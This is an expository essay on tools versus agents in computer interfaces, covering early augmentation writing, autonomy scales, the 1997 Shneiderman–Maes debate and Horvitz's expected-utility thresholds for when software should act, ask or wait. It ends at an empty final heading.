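# Tools versus agents in computer interfaces, and what people want to delegate to AI

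## What is meant by a tool, an agent and delegation

Designers of computer interfaces distinguish between tools and agents. A tool is software that does what the user directly commands, one step at a time, with results the user can foresee. An agent is software that takes a goal from the user, chooses its own steps and acts on the user's behalf. Delegation means handing all or part of a task to someone or something else, and people delegated to secretaries and travel agents long before they could delegate to programs. Designers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether to build tools or agents. Agents that run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made it a practical question for ordinary users which tasks they would delegate and on what conditions.

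Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's evening flight from Boston to Los Angeles, where she has a meeting at noon the next day. If she rebooks with a tool, such as the airline's website, she enters the date, sorts the flights by arrival time, reads the fare rules, picks the 7 a.m. departure and pays. Nothing happens until she clicks, she knows roughly what each click will do, and she can go back a page if she enters the wrong date. Designers call this style direct manipulation, in which the user changes visible objects through quick, reversible actions with immediate results.

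With an agent, she types that she needs to be in Los Angeles before noon, in an aisle seat if possible, and puts her phone away. The agent searches several airlines, compares a connection through Denver with a nonstop flight that costs $200 more, fills in the forms and pays with her stored card. This saves her perhaps twenty minutes, but she loses some predictability, the degree to which a user can tell beforehand what the software will do. The agent may book the connection when she would have preferred to pay for the nonstop, and a paid ticket is harder to undo than a wrong date on a form.

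Two related terms are augmentation, which helps a person do a task, and automation, which does the task in the person's place. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. By that definition, the airline's website automates the sorting of flights, which a clerk with a printed timetable once did by eye, and this augments the user's choice of flight. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) go further in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, arguing that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The label therefore depends on how one defines the task, and it is usually sensible to define it as the user would, which here is getting to Los Angeles.

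### Augmentation and the thinking machine

The augmentation view has two founding texts, and both leave some room for agents. When the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), a person with a problem formulated it one day, spent the next day with a programmer and waited until the following week for a long sheet of numbers. Licklider wanted people and computers to work closely enough to think through a problem together as it unfolded. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations for which the computer had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot graphs. In his words, it would do the "clerical operations that fill the intervals between decisions". It would also evaluate possible courses of action where there was enough basis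 for a formal statistical analysis, but he expected it to remain secondary to people in diagnosis and pattern-matching.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from two existing arrangements. In one, the machine extends the human arm or eye, and the operator supplies all the initiative. In the other, engineers have tried to automate everything and failed, and the remaining operators do what wasn't feasible to automate. He thought these operators were there "more to help than to be helped". Users of partly reliable automation still make this complaint.

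Licklider also described the difference between commanding a tool and instructing an agent, using the same trip as his example. He remarked that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route. People give each other goals and some criterion for knowing when the job is done, but they had to give computers "courses", the exact steps in order. Licklider wanted computers to accept goals, and he saw two ways to achieve this. Programs might learn to devise their own procedures, which would make them agents in present terms. Or the operator might call up ready-made routines by name and string them together like words in a sentence, which would make the computer a much better tool. He considered the second approach simpler and thought researchers had neglected it.

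Two years later, Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) moved the emphasis from the machine to its user. He used "augmentation" to mean increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. In his opening example, an architect works at a large screen with a computer that Engelbart calls a "clerk". The architect makes every design decision, placing the building on a steep hillside and then altering it. The clerk does the arithmetic and reports, for example, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

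Engelbart proposed to improve a whole system: a trained human being together with his artifacts, language and methods. Training was one of his four means of augmentation, on a par with the computer. He was willing to consider changes that required years of special training, at least in some research settings, because he believed that the means of handling symbols shape what people can think. Most software makers would now treat a long learning period as a defect. To illustrate his belief, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. He wrote more slowly and less precisely, and he asked what would have become of commerce, government and careful argument in a civilisation that had only such pencils.

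His own fictional example is less clear-cut, though. Much of the report is an imagined demonstration by a user named Joe, who at one point starts a procedure in which the computer asks questions and he answers them. Joe remarks that the computer is now "in the executive seat". A designer today would call this a mixed-initiative interface, one in which either the user or the software may take the next step.

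McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) had already set out the rival aim in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for ten men and two months to work on machines that would use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They conjectured that one can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but did not discuss who would use the machine or what that person would still do.

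Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions some day, and he defended symbiosis as the best use of the interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Engelbart's argument was also partly about timing, since he thought useful work could begin at once, without waiting for more intelligent computers. So a good part of the original disagreement was about what to build first. A reader who thinks the interim is now ending can accept nearly everything in both texts and still prefer agents. Neither text develops at length the further argument that people should keep the thinking for its own sake.

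Neither author had evidence from users, since the systems did not exist. The one training result in Engelbart's report, that professionals gained striking abilities after fifteen hours, comes from Joe's fictional demonstration. Engelbart recommended a test in which four to six programmers would build aids for their own programming, to see within a year or so whether they had clearly become better at it.

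### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which software acts without the user's involvement. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale of autonomy in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which concerns remotely controlled underwater vehicles. They did not expect a fully autonomous robot to be available for such work, so they laid out the possibilities short of one. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything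 and ignores the person.

The table described a single step of decision, but later writers applied it to whole systems. Johnson and colleagues object to this and also doubt that the levels form a proper order. A program that narrows the options ranks low on the scale, but it may greatly influence the decision if the person has no other way to learn what the options are. If the website shows our traveller three flights and leaves out the one that would suit her best, she still makes the final choice but can't choose that flight.

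Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system's level of automation has to be described separately for each. A traveller might let software gather every fare and rank the results, choose a flight herself, and let the software fill in the payment form. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Someone who stops comparing flights has to start checking the software's comparisons, which may call for different skills.

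For agents built on language models, a newer scale starts from the person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, ask what role the user plays, and they distinguish five. They illustrate them with one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and hold the agent's model and software fixed throughout. The cancelled flight works just as well:

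- As an operator, the traveller runs the search herself. The agent may summarise the fare rules when she asks or suggest a filter, but it carries out nothing that she has not invoked or approved.
- As a collaborator, she edits a plan that the agent has drafted, and the two divide the work. It searches other airlines while she finds out whether the meeting can move. She can take over the half-completed booking whenever she likes.
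- As a consultant, she gives advice and the agent leads. It asks whether she would rather pay $200 more or change planes, and revises its plan when she answers. She steers by sending messages and may have no means of taking over the booking form.
- As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or is about to do something consequential. It has already picked the flight, and it asks whether it may pay. Such a request for permission before a particular action is an approval prompt.
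- As an observer, she receives a ticket. She can read a log of what the agent did, and she has an emergency off-switch, but she cannot otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues do not rank these roles from worse to better. They consider the operator's role well suited to high-stakes expert work and to people who are trying to learn a skill, and the approver's role well suited to tasks with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They think the risks of the observer's role may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but make exceptions for closed test environments and for problems so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

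Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that it does not simply follow from how capable the agent is. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. This seems right, and it affects how to read any survey, because someone who says "I would not let an agent do that" may doubt the agent's competence or may want to stay involved however competent it is. Autonomy and capability are hard to separate in practice. To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose running an agent alone on a set of tasks and then adding human involvement, round by round, until it reaches a pass mark. But an agent that never consults anyone and does the job badly would get a low autonomy score, so the score reflects skill as well as design.

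*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, uses the five roles to measure autonomy and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. There are other scales, such as the Human Agency Scale, which researchers have used in surveys of workers, and the same label can mean different things in different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes one in which the "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a human invokes it, whereas in the scheme of Feng and colleagues the consultant is the user and the agent leads. A statement that people prefer "level 3" or a "consultant" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale it refers to.

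Many real arrangements fall around the consultant's and approver's roles. In bounded autonomy, the agent does much of the work within set limits, and the person keeps review or the final decision. The traveller might allow any nonstop flight under $600 and ask to see it before the agent pays. How closely she should check depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Matching reliance to a system's reliability in this way is called calibrated trust. If the agent is rarely wrong, checking every booking closely wastes the time she meant to save. If it often makes mistakes and she approves its bookings without checking, she will sooner or later miss a meeting.

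### What people want, what they report and what they do

There are at least three ways to study which of the five roles people prefer, and they may give different answers. One can ask people what they would want, ask them what they do now, or watch them. What people say they want or would do is a stated preference, and what records or experiments show them doing is observed behaviour. People's reports of their own past conduct fall somewhere between the two, because they concern real events but are shaped by memory and by ideas of how a careful person behaves.

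The traveller might tell a pollster that she would insist on approving every purchase, and tell an interviewer that she reads each approval prompt. Yet the agent's log might show eleven approvals in a row, each within two seconds. Both of her answers could still be honest, because the pollster asked about an agent she had to imagine and the interviewer asked about a habit she believes she has. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the approver's role.

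Usage logs give only partial evidence of what people want to delegate. A log can show that a user approved an action, but not whether the user trusted the agent, was in a hurry or had given up on the settings menu. Logs also cover only people who already use the product, and they reflect its defaults. An agent that asks for approval at every step will produce many approvals whatever its users want. Stated preferences have faults too, but they can cover people who have never used an agent and arrangements that nobody has built yet.

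People misjudged how they spent their working time long before this software existed. In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he considered work. He was the only subject, he knew the sample was inadequate, and he soon noticed that his main activity was keeping records. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, and instructing an assistant how to plot them. He once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He also found that his choice of problems depended to an embarrassing extent on whether the clerical work was feasible. If someone had asked him beforehand which part of his work he most wanted to delegate to a machine, he might not have mentioned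 plotting graphs.

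## The 1997 debate between Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes

Licklider and Engelbart wrote about systems that did not exist yet. By the mid-1990s ordinary people were clicking on windows and icons and a few laboratories had working agents, so designers had something concrete to disagree about. Ben Shneiderman, who headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, debated in public twice in 1997. The first debate was in January at IUI 97, a conference on intelligent user interfaces, and the second was in March at CHI 97, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Excerpts from both appeared that autumn as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Shneiderman argued for tools and Maes for agents, though they agreed about more than the title suggests.

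### The positions before they met

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. He had noticed that a few programs delighted their users while most met with grudging acceptance or hostility, and in *Direct Manipulation* (1983) he tried to work out why. The popular programs included full-screen text editors, the spreadsheet VisiCalc and arcade video games. They all had the visible objects and quick, reversible actions that define direct manipulation, and users pointed or pressed a labelled button instead of typing a command in the right syntax. His favourite example was driving. A driver who wants to go left turns the wheel left, sees the road swing round and corrects the turn. Shneiderman thought much office software of the time was like a car whose driver types LEFT 30 DEGREES and then another command to find out where the car is.

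He claimed that these features let users see whether each action brings them closer to their goal, worry less about a step because they can undo it, and predict what the system will do because they started the action themselves. He had some performance data, such as one researcher's finding that people needed about half as long with full-screen editors as with line-by-line editors, but much of his evidence was users' enthusiasm. He also acknowledged that detailed flowcharts had not helped programmers understand or debug code, that icons could take as long to learn as words, and that a picture could mislead users about what the system allowed. He conceded that the approach might not suit some complex applications.

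Apple produced the best-known picture of the alternative in *Knowledge Navigator* (1987), a five-minute video showing a professor whose computer had an agent in the form of a bow-tied young man. Bud Colligan, the Apple manager who funded the video, recalls in Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about* that the team made it in six weeks for a speech to universities. He says it had nothing to do with the company's product strategy, although the press hailed it as Apple's new vision.

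Maes was building agents that were much more modest in scope. Her best-known article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), describes agents for sorting mail, scheduling meetings, filtering news and choosing books or music. According to *Agents*, a set of lecture notes from Brandeis University, she saw two problems: how an agent acquires the knowledge to help (competence), and how a user comes to feel comfortable delegating to it (trust). She wanted to solve both with one method. The agent would start with little knowledge and learn by watching its user, while the user learned what to expect of the agent.

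*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) explains how this worked. Each time the user dealt with a message, the mail agent stored what she did, along with the message's sender, the keywords in its subject line and whether she had replied. When a new message arrived, the agent looked up the most similar stored cases, perhaps five, and predicted the action she had taken in the closest ones. Features that had gone with particular actions in the past counted for more, so if she always filed one sender's mail in the same folder, the sender's name weighed heavily. The agent also calculated its confidence in the prediction. Above a "tell-me" threshold it suggested the action, and above a higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking and kept a record for her to inspect. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, the agent moved between level 5 and level 8 according to its confidence. The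 user set both thresholds separately for each action, and could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse.

Maes and Kozierok agreed with Shneiderman that people would feel they had lost control and understanding if an agent was sophisticated from the start. This was one reason they had their agent learn gradually. Seven scheduling agents worked through several months' worth of meeting problems and came to make mostly correct predictions, with low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. This evidence was thin, though, because the users were simulated and tests with real people in their own office had only just begun.

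The harshest critic of agents was Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality. In *Agents of Alienation* (1995), he called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He thought an agent would have a cartoon model of its user and show her a cartoon of the world, so someone interested in Balinese ritual would end up with a travel game show. He also expected advertising to become the art of controlling agents. In *My Problem with Agents*, a shorter piece that responds to Maes by name, he predicted "counter-agent agencies" that would learn the inner workings of agents to attract them, and he asked what would happen when agents shopped for medicine or a child's education.

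His main objection was that people defer to a program that is supposed to be smart and limit themselves to the categories it can represent, which makes it look smarter still. He offered little evidence beyond his observations of owners of Apple's Newton, a handheld computer, awkwardly adapting to it to take simple notes. He said he would be satisfied if users could read and edit the agent's profile of them. But he added that it would then no longer be an agent, because in his view a program is an agent only while its user declines to understand it.

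### Shneiderman's case

Shneiderman opened with videotaped demonstrations. In his laboratory's FilmFinder, 1,500 films appear on one screen as coloured dots, arranged by year from left to right and by popularity from bottom to top. The user drags a slider to remove films that are too long, presses a button to keep only dramas, and zooms in on recent hits. The display responds within a tenth of a second. When fewer than 25 films are left, their titles appear, and clicking one shows a description and the cast. The user narrows the selection until she sees something she likes, without having to state a goal, and can widen it again just as quickly.

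Shneiderman's example of what no agent would anticipate came from Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice. The screen showed 4,700 young offenders aged 10 to 19, plotting the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan against age. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases had taken far longer. His team took some yellow lines on the screen for a bug. When they clicked on them, they found that the cases all came from one county, on one day, with the same charge of narcotics possession. The police had made a series of drug busts, and officials had put the whole group on treatment plans at the same time. He said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to look for every pattern that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. The example shows how good the eye is at finding patterns, but nobody had tried an agent on the same records for comparison.

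Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue of the debate. He argued that people will take responsibility for a decision if they understand the display, can predict what an action will do and feel in control of it. His paper for IUI 97, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, describes how an adaptive system can undermine this. After a surprising change, users have to stop and see what happened, and they may be unable to predict the next change or get back to where they were. Asking them beforehand helps, he wrote, but the questions may disrupt their thinking and annoy them, as approval prompts can nearly thirty years later. He complained that agent designers usually avoided the question of who was responsible for failures and rarely gave users a way to monitor the agent. He also disliked newspaper stories that blamed "the computer"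 for problems caused by a programmer or an operator.

Shneiderman favoured automation that people specified explicitly. His models were the control panel, cruise control, the car radio that stores a station when the driver holds down a button, and the macro, a sequence of actions that the user records once and replays. He distrusted software that guessed what users wanted. He discussed EAGER, a program that watched for repeated actions and displayed a small smiling cat offering to finish the job. Its designer had tested it with seven people and succeeded on two specific tasks, but the approach had proved hard to generalise. Shneiderman also thought users would quickly stop trusting a program that was occasionally wrong.

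Shneiderman objected to human-like interfaces partly because earlier ones had failed commercially, including talking bank terminals, talking cars and Microsoft's Bob, which put cartoon partners on the screen. This is weak evidence, since products fail for many reasons. But he also argued that a human face misleads users about what the machine can do, makes its behaviour harder to predict and takes away the feeling of having done the job oneself. Thomas Erickson, in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, distinguishes software that adapts to its user from software that presents itself as a living character, both of which are called "agents". Most of these objections concern the character. Maes did not disagree with them, and told the audience that the most successful agents so far were practically invisible.

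Shneiderman ended by demanding that designers test their systems instead of asserting that they were friendlier or more natural. He wanted them to measure how long people took to learn real tasks, how fast they worked, how many errors they made and how much they remembered later, with satisfaction as a secondary measure. He had the stronger evidence by this standard, since his group had found that people located information faster with FilmFinder and a similar program for houses than with queries in ordinary language. But the comparison was with the query software of the early 1990s, and neither debater had an experiment that compared a good visual display with a good agent.

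### Maes's case

Maes defined a software agent by four differences from the software of the time. It is personalised to its user's habits and interests. It is proactive, so it may bring up something the user has not asked about. It keeps running while the user does other things, and it adapts as the user's interests change. Maes compared it to a travel agent who buys a ticket based on what he knows about the customer.

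Maes gave three reasons for wanting such software. First, existing interfaces dated from a time when a computer held a limited number of files, which stayed where their owner put them. The Web gave people access to a vast network that many others were constantly changing, and she thought nobody could draw a useful picture of it. Second, the users had changed from professionals to consumers who could not program their video recorders. Third, the number of things people had to keep track of kept growing. Past a certain load, she said, a person has to delegate, as professors do with students and managers with assistants. In a 1995 interview preserved by Elon University, she acknowledged that a task given to someone else "will never be done quite the way you want".

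Most of the agents she described only made suggestions. Letizia looked ahead from the Web page on the screen and pointed out links that matched its user's interests. Firefly recommended films and music, and Yenta introduced people who shared an unusual interest. Kasbah, however, traded for its users. A student with a U2 album to sell could tell a Kasbah agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, take up to two months, and hold out for a high price until the time was nearly up. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents. Maes's group had tried Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing a trial for 15,000 at MIT, though she gave no results.

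Kasbah is a good example of bounded autonomy, because the worst price the student can get is one she has already accepted. It fits Maes's definition poorly, though, because the student sets the starting price, floor, deadline and bargaining style herself, so the agent doesn't need to learn her tastes. Shneiderman could have called these settings a control panel. He objected much more to software that infers what people want than to software that carries out a precise instruction while they are away.

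Maes's car-repair analogy is a better argument for agents of any kind than the argument from overload, because it does not depend on bad interfaces or on being busy. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still would not fix it, because she did not want to bother with fixing cars. Improving direct manipulation would not answer this argument. She similarly said that people sometimes want to be couch potatoes and have a film suggested to them, without moving any sliders.

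Maes also used the car analogy to answer her critics. Critics said that agents make people dumb, and she agreed to some extent. She would never learn about cars, but that did not matter as long as she could always call a mechanic, and it left her time to learn other things. Critics also said that users give up all control, and she replied that they give up only the details. She tells the mechanic what to fix but not how, and she is content if the job is more or less satisfactory and saves her time.

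These replies work well for car engines but are less convincing against Lanier, whose complaint was about taste and judgement more than skill. A mechanic does not gradually change what his customer wants from a car, whereas Lanier feared that a program that chose someone's music would gradually change their taste. A customer can also hold a mechanic responsible by complaining, refusing to pay or suing, and none of these works on a program. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but she did not see why the problem was specific to agents rather than software in general. One answer is that the user of a tool chooses each action before it takes effect, while the user of an agent may learn of it only afterwards.

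### Where they agreed

Maes wrote in her position statement for CHI 97 that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation" (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*). On stage, however, she called agents and direct manipulation complementary. She said that an agent uses an application much as a person does, so the application still needs a good interface, and that users must be able to bypass the agent. She closed by saying that users have to understand what the agent does and what its limits are, and should never feel out of control, even when they have handed a task over. Shneiderman said that he could have written her slide himself, and that there were now two Pattie Maeses and he preferred the new one.

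Shneiderman also shifted his position, by what he called half a point. He distinguished the surface that the user sees, which should be predictable, from the level "below the table", where software may adapt freely. When someone saves a file, the computer makes complicated decisions about where on the disk to put the pieces, but the user sees only that the file is saved and can be opened again. Similarly, a car engine adjusts to temperature and air pressure while the accelerator pedal keeps working the same way. He was happy to place Firefly's recommendation method below the table, and pointed out with some pleasure that the word "agent" appeared nowhere on the Firefly site, although the company had once been called Agents, Inc. Maes in turn proposed a FilmFinder in which an agent highlights the parts of the display that its user may like.

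The compromise works for disks and engines because everyone agrees on what counts as success. It is harder to apply to Firefly, where a predictable interface can still produce quite unpredictable results. A user can predict that clicking the button will produce a list of films, but not which films, and the choice of films is what she cares about.

Maes limited her claims when someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems. She said she worked on problems where an error did little harm, such as suggesting the wrong Web page, because she believed it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Shneiderman replied that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to disengage it in an emergency, even when it could have helped. These answers did not directly conflict much. Maes thought she and Shneiderman differed largely because he studied trained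 professionals with well-organised data, while she studied casual users of the Web.

An accident at CHI 97 illustrated the remaining disagreement. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, used it to photograph the speakers during the debate, and almost all the pictures came out blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind them. Shneiderman divided the responsibility among himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving no feedback. The error was minor, of the kind Maes allowed for, but nobody discovered it until the event was over. Horvitz (1999) later took up the debate in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* and proposed ways to combine automated services with direct manipulation.

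### What became of the forecasts

Shneiderman was right that direct manipulation had a long future. Nielsen (2023), in *Direct Manipulation*, still ranks it among the most influential ideas in interface design, while noting its limits in precision and accessibility. Maes had written that direct manipulation would have to give way if untrained consumers were to use computers effectively, but people who had never owned a computer took to phones that they operate by tapping and swiping. Shneiderman had also hoped for screens with 4,000 or more items. Analysts use displays of that kind, but phones pushed everyday software towards showing less at a time.

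Maes was right about the Web's importance and about overload, and recommendation is now an ordinary part of shopping, music and film services. Shneiderman also expected Firefly's method, which matches each user with others of similar taste, to become important in many fields. To find things on the Web, though, most people came to type a few words into a search engine rather than use a map or a personal agent. Users still started each search themselves, and the complex processing happened out of sight.

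The more ambitious agents took far longer than Maes expected. In 1995 she suspected that her mail agent would become a product within about two years, according to Elon University. Google's Priority Inbox, which learns which messages matter to a user, came out in 2010. The press release for the debate, CHI 97's *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), described successful agents as "very rare", and Maes acknowledged in MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995) that they were not very intelligent yet. In *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, Willison (2024) remarked on how close the latest demonstrations had come to a concept almost forty years old. Agents built on language models now do much of what Maes described, so I think she was right about the direction but expected it decades too early.

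One of Maes's agents did get the kind of test Shneiderman had asked for. The Remembrance Agent, which she had mentioned in the debate, shows its user old messages and notes related to whatever is on the screen. Rhodes and Maes (2000) evaluated it along with two similar programs and concluded that people retrieved and used more information than they would with ordinary search engines. This supports her claim that a proactive program can supply information its user would not have looked for. But these programs only make suggestions, so the results are little evidence about software that buys or sells.

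Shneiderman's worst forecast was about language. He noted that commercial programs for querying databases in plain English had disappeared, and concluded that natural language interaction had not been a success. That was true in 1997, but in *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star computer, Johnson and Roberts had more carefully left open which style of interaction users would prefer once natural-language software improved. It has since improved, and people routinely type requests to chatbots in ordinary sentences. Shneiderman also said that the social interface was not the future of computing, but chatbots now converse in the first person. A questioner at the debate had anticipated this, at least for speech, citing Stanford research to argue that once a computer talks, nobody can stop people from treating it as a person.

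Shneiderman was more accurate about speech itself. He doubted that it would become a generally usable tool, but expected it to be useful to disabled people and to anyone who was on the move or whose hands or eyes were busy. Voice assistants have since become common, and phones have made it ordinary to use a computer on the move, so these niches grew larger than he implied. But he also raised an objection that better speech recognition does not remove. Speaking takes up short-term and working memory, he said, which people also need for solving problems, whereas they can point at something while they go on thinking.

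### Which arguments depended on weak software

Several of Shneiderman's objections were about the programs of his time. He doubted that an agent could act on a vaguely stated goal, but language models often can. He also thought nobody could program an agent to anticipate every odd pattern in the juvenile-justice records. That is no longer necessary, because someone can give a model all 4,700 records and ask what looks strange, and it may well find the drug busts. But an agent still cannot infer a preference that the user has not formed. The traveller whose flight was cancelled may not know whether she would pay $200 more for a nonstop until she sees the two itineraries side by side. FilmFinder was good for such cases because people discovered what they wanted while they looked.

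Part of Maes's case also rested on bad software. In 1997 the video recorder blinking 12:00 was a favourite symbol of helpless users, and the CHI 97 press release mentions the fix, a broadcast time signal that set the clock. This automation was very predictable and used no model of the user. But better interfaces don't remove people's wish to be rid of chores or their shortage of attention, and better agents make delegation a more attractive response to both.

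Maes restricted agents to tasks where mistakes do little harm because the agents she had were unreliable. More reliable agents justify relaxing that restriction, though by less than one might think. The expected harm from a task is the error rate multiplied by the harm each error does. A wrong Web page wastes a few seconds whoever suggests it, while a wrong flight can waste a day. If a new agent makes a tenth as many mistakes as its predecessor, but its user gives it tasks on which each mistake does a hundred times as much harm, mistakes will do ten times as much harm over the same number of tasks.

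The argument about responsibility hardly depends on how good the software is. A better agent fails less often, but when it does fail, someone still has to answer for the result, and the user may know less about how it came about than she would with a tool. The argument that people want to feel they did the work themselves hardly depends on it either, and a more capable agent may even weaken that feeling. Neither Shneiderman nor Maes had data on whether most users have that wish, as he believed, or would mostly rather be couch potatoes, as she thought they sometimes are.

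Lanier's prediction about advertising has become more pressing as agents have improved. Website owners have long tailored their pages to search engines' ranking methods, and attackers now hide instructions in pages for agents to read. They have more to gain from manipulating an agent that can use a credit card than one that only recommends music. Lanier's proposed remedy, a profile that users can inspect and edit, is also easier to build than he supposed, because a language model can keep its notes about a user in plain sentences. Users can correct these notes and still let the agent work from them unattended, although Lanier thought such an editor would destroy the agent by exposing it.

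## Rules for when software should act, ask or wait

Users of Maes and Kozierok's mail agent had to guess where to set its "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, showed how to calculate such thresholds from how good or bad each outcome would be. He also thought designers should develop direct manipulation and agents together, rather than build a clever agent to patch a bad interface or give up useful automation to keep everything manual.

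Most of Horvitz's twelve principles for mixed-initiative interfaces follow from the fact that software is often wrong about what its user wants. The software should estimate its uncertainty and ask when the answer is worth the interruption. Users should be able to start it, dismiss it and correct its results with little effort. It should time its actions for moments when the user can spare the attention, and when it is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly.

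### How LookOut worked

Horvitz tried out these principles in LookOut, which added automatic scheduling to Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, such as a colleague's suggestion to meet the next afternoon, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier that Horvitz trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not.

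If the probability is high enough, LookOut works out the date, treating "tomorrow" in yesterday's message as today. It then opens the calendar and fills in a draft appointment, which the user can edit before saving. If it can't identify a time, it shows the most relevant day, week or month and lets the user fill in the rest. Even a wrong guess usually opens the calendar near the right place.

When the probability that the user wants help is middling, LookOut asks before acting. In one mode, an animated character speaks the question and listens for answers such as "yeah" or "go away". If the user ignores it, the character makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. It waits longer before doing so when the user is more likely to want help. Horvitz also measured how long several people spent on a message before turning to the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so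 LookOut times its offers to match. LookOut shows that the design was feasible, but Horvitz did not test whether it saved time by comparing people working with and without it.

### Calculating the thresholds

Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Then:

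value of acting = p × (value of rightly acting) + (1 − p) × (value of wrongly acting)

value of waiting = p × (value of wrongly waiting) + (1 − p) × (value of rightly waiting)

Two differences matter. The benefit B is how much better it is to act than to wait when the user wants the action, or the value of rightly acting minus the value of wrongly waiting. The harm H is how much worse it is to act than to wait when she does not want it, or the value of rightly waiting minus the value of wrongly acting. Acting and waiting are equally good when p × B = (1 − p) × H. Solving for p gives the threshold:

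p* = H / (H + B)

The software should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above a threshold, and wait when it is below. For example, if the harm from an unwanted action is nine times the benefit of a wanted one, the software should act only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that the user wants the action.

Here are some invented values for drafting an appointment, including a third option, asking:

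| | She wants it | She does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 |

Wrongly waiting is worth 0.4 because she can still make the appointment herself. If the software can only act or wait, H is 1 and B is 0.6, so the threshold is 1/1.6, or 0.625.

Asking is worth 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 + 0.1p. Waiting is worth 1 − 0.6p, so asking is better than waiting when p is above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Acting is worth p, so it is better than asking when p is above 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The software should therefore wait when p is below 0.43, ask when it is between 0.43 and 0.78, and act when it is higher. Asking has its largest advantage when p is 0.625, where it is worth about 0.76 and the other two options are worth 0.625 each. But if she is concentrating on something else and the interruption lowers the value of asking by another 0.15, asking is never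 the best option.

Suppose the action is irreversible, such as buying the traveller a non-refundable ticket, and an unwanted purchase is worth −4. (Horvitz puts his values between 0 and 1, but the thresholds depend only on the relative sizes of the differences between values, not on the scale.) Acting is now worth 5p − 4, which is more than asking is worth only when p is above 4.7/4.9, or about 0.96, so the software should still ask when it is 95 per cent sure the traveller wants the ticket. The lower threshold stays at 0.43 because neither waiting nor asking risks an unapproved purchase.

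The thresholds also shift with circumstances. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and less on a large screen where it covers nothing important. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users enter their own values for harm and benefit or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold directly still implies a judgement about harm and benefit, though the user may not know what that judgement is.

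### What the rule assumes

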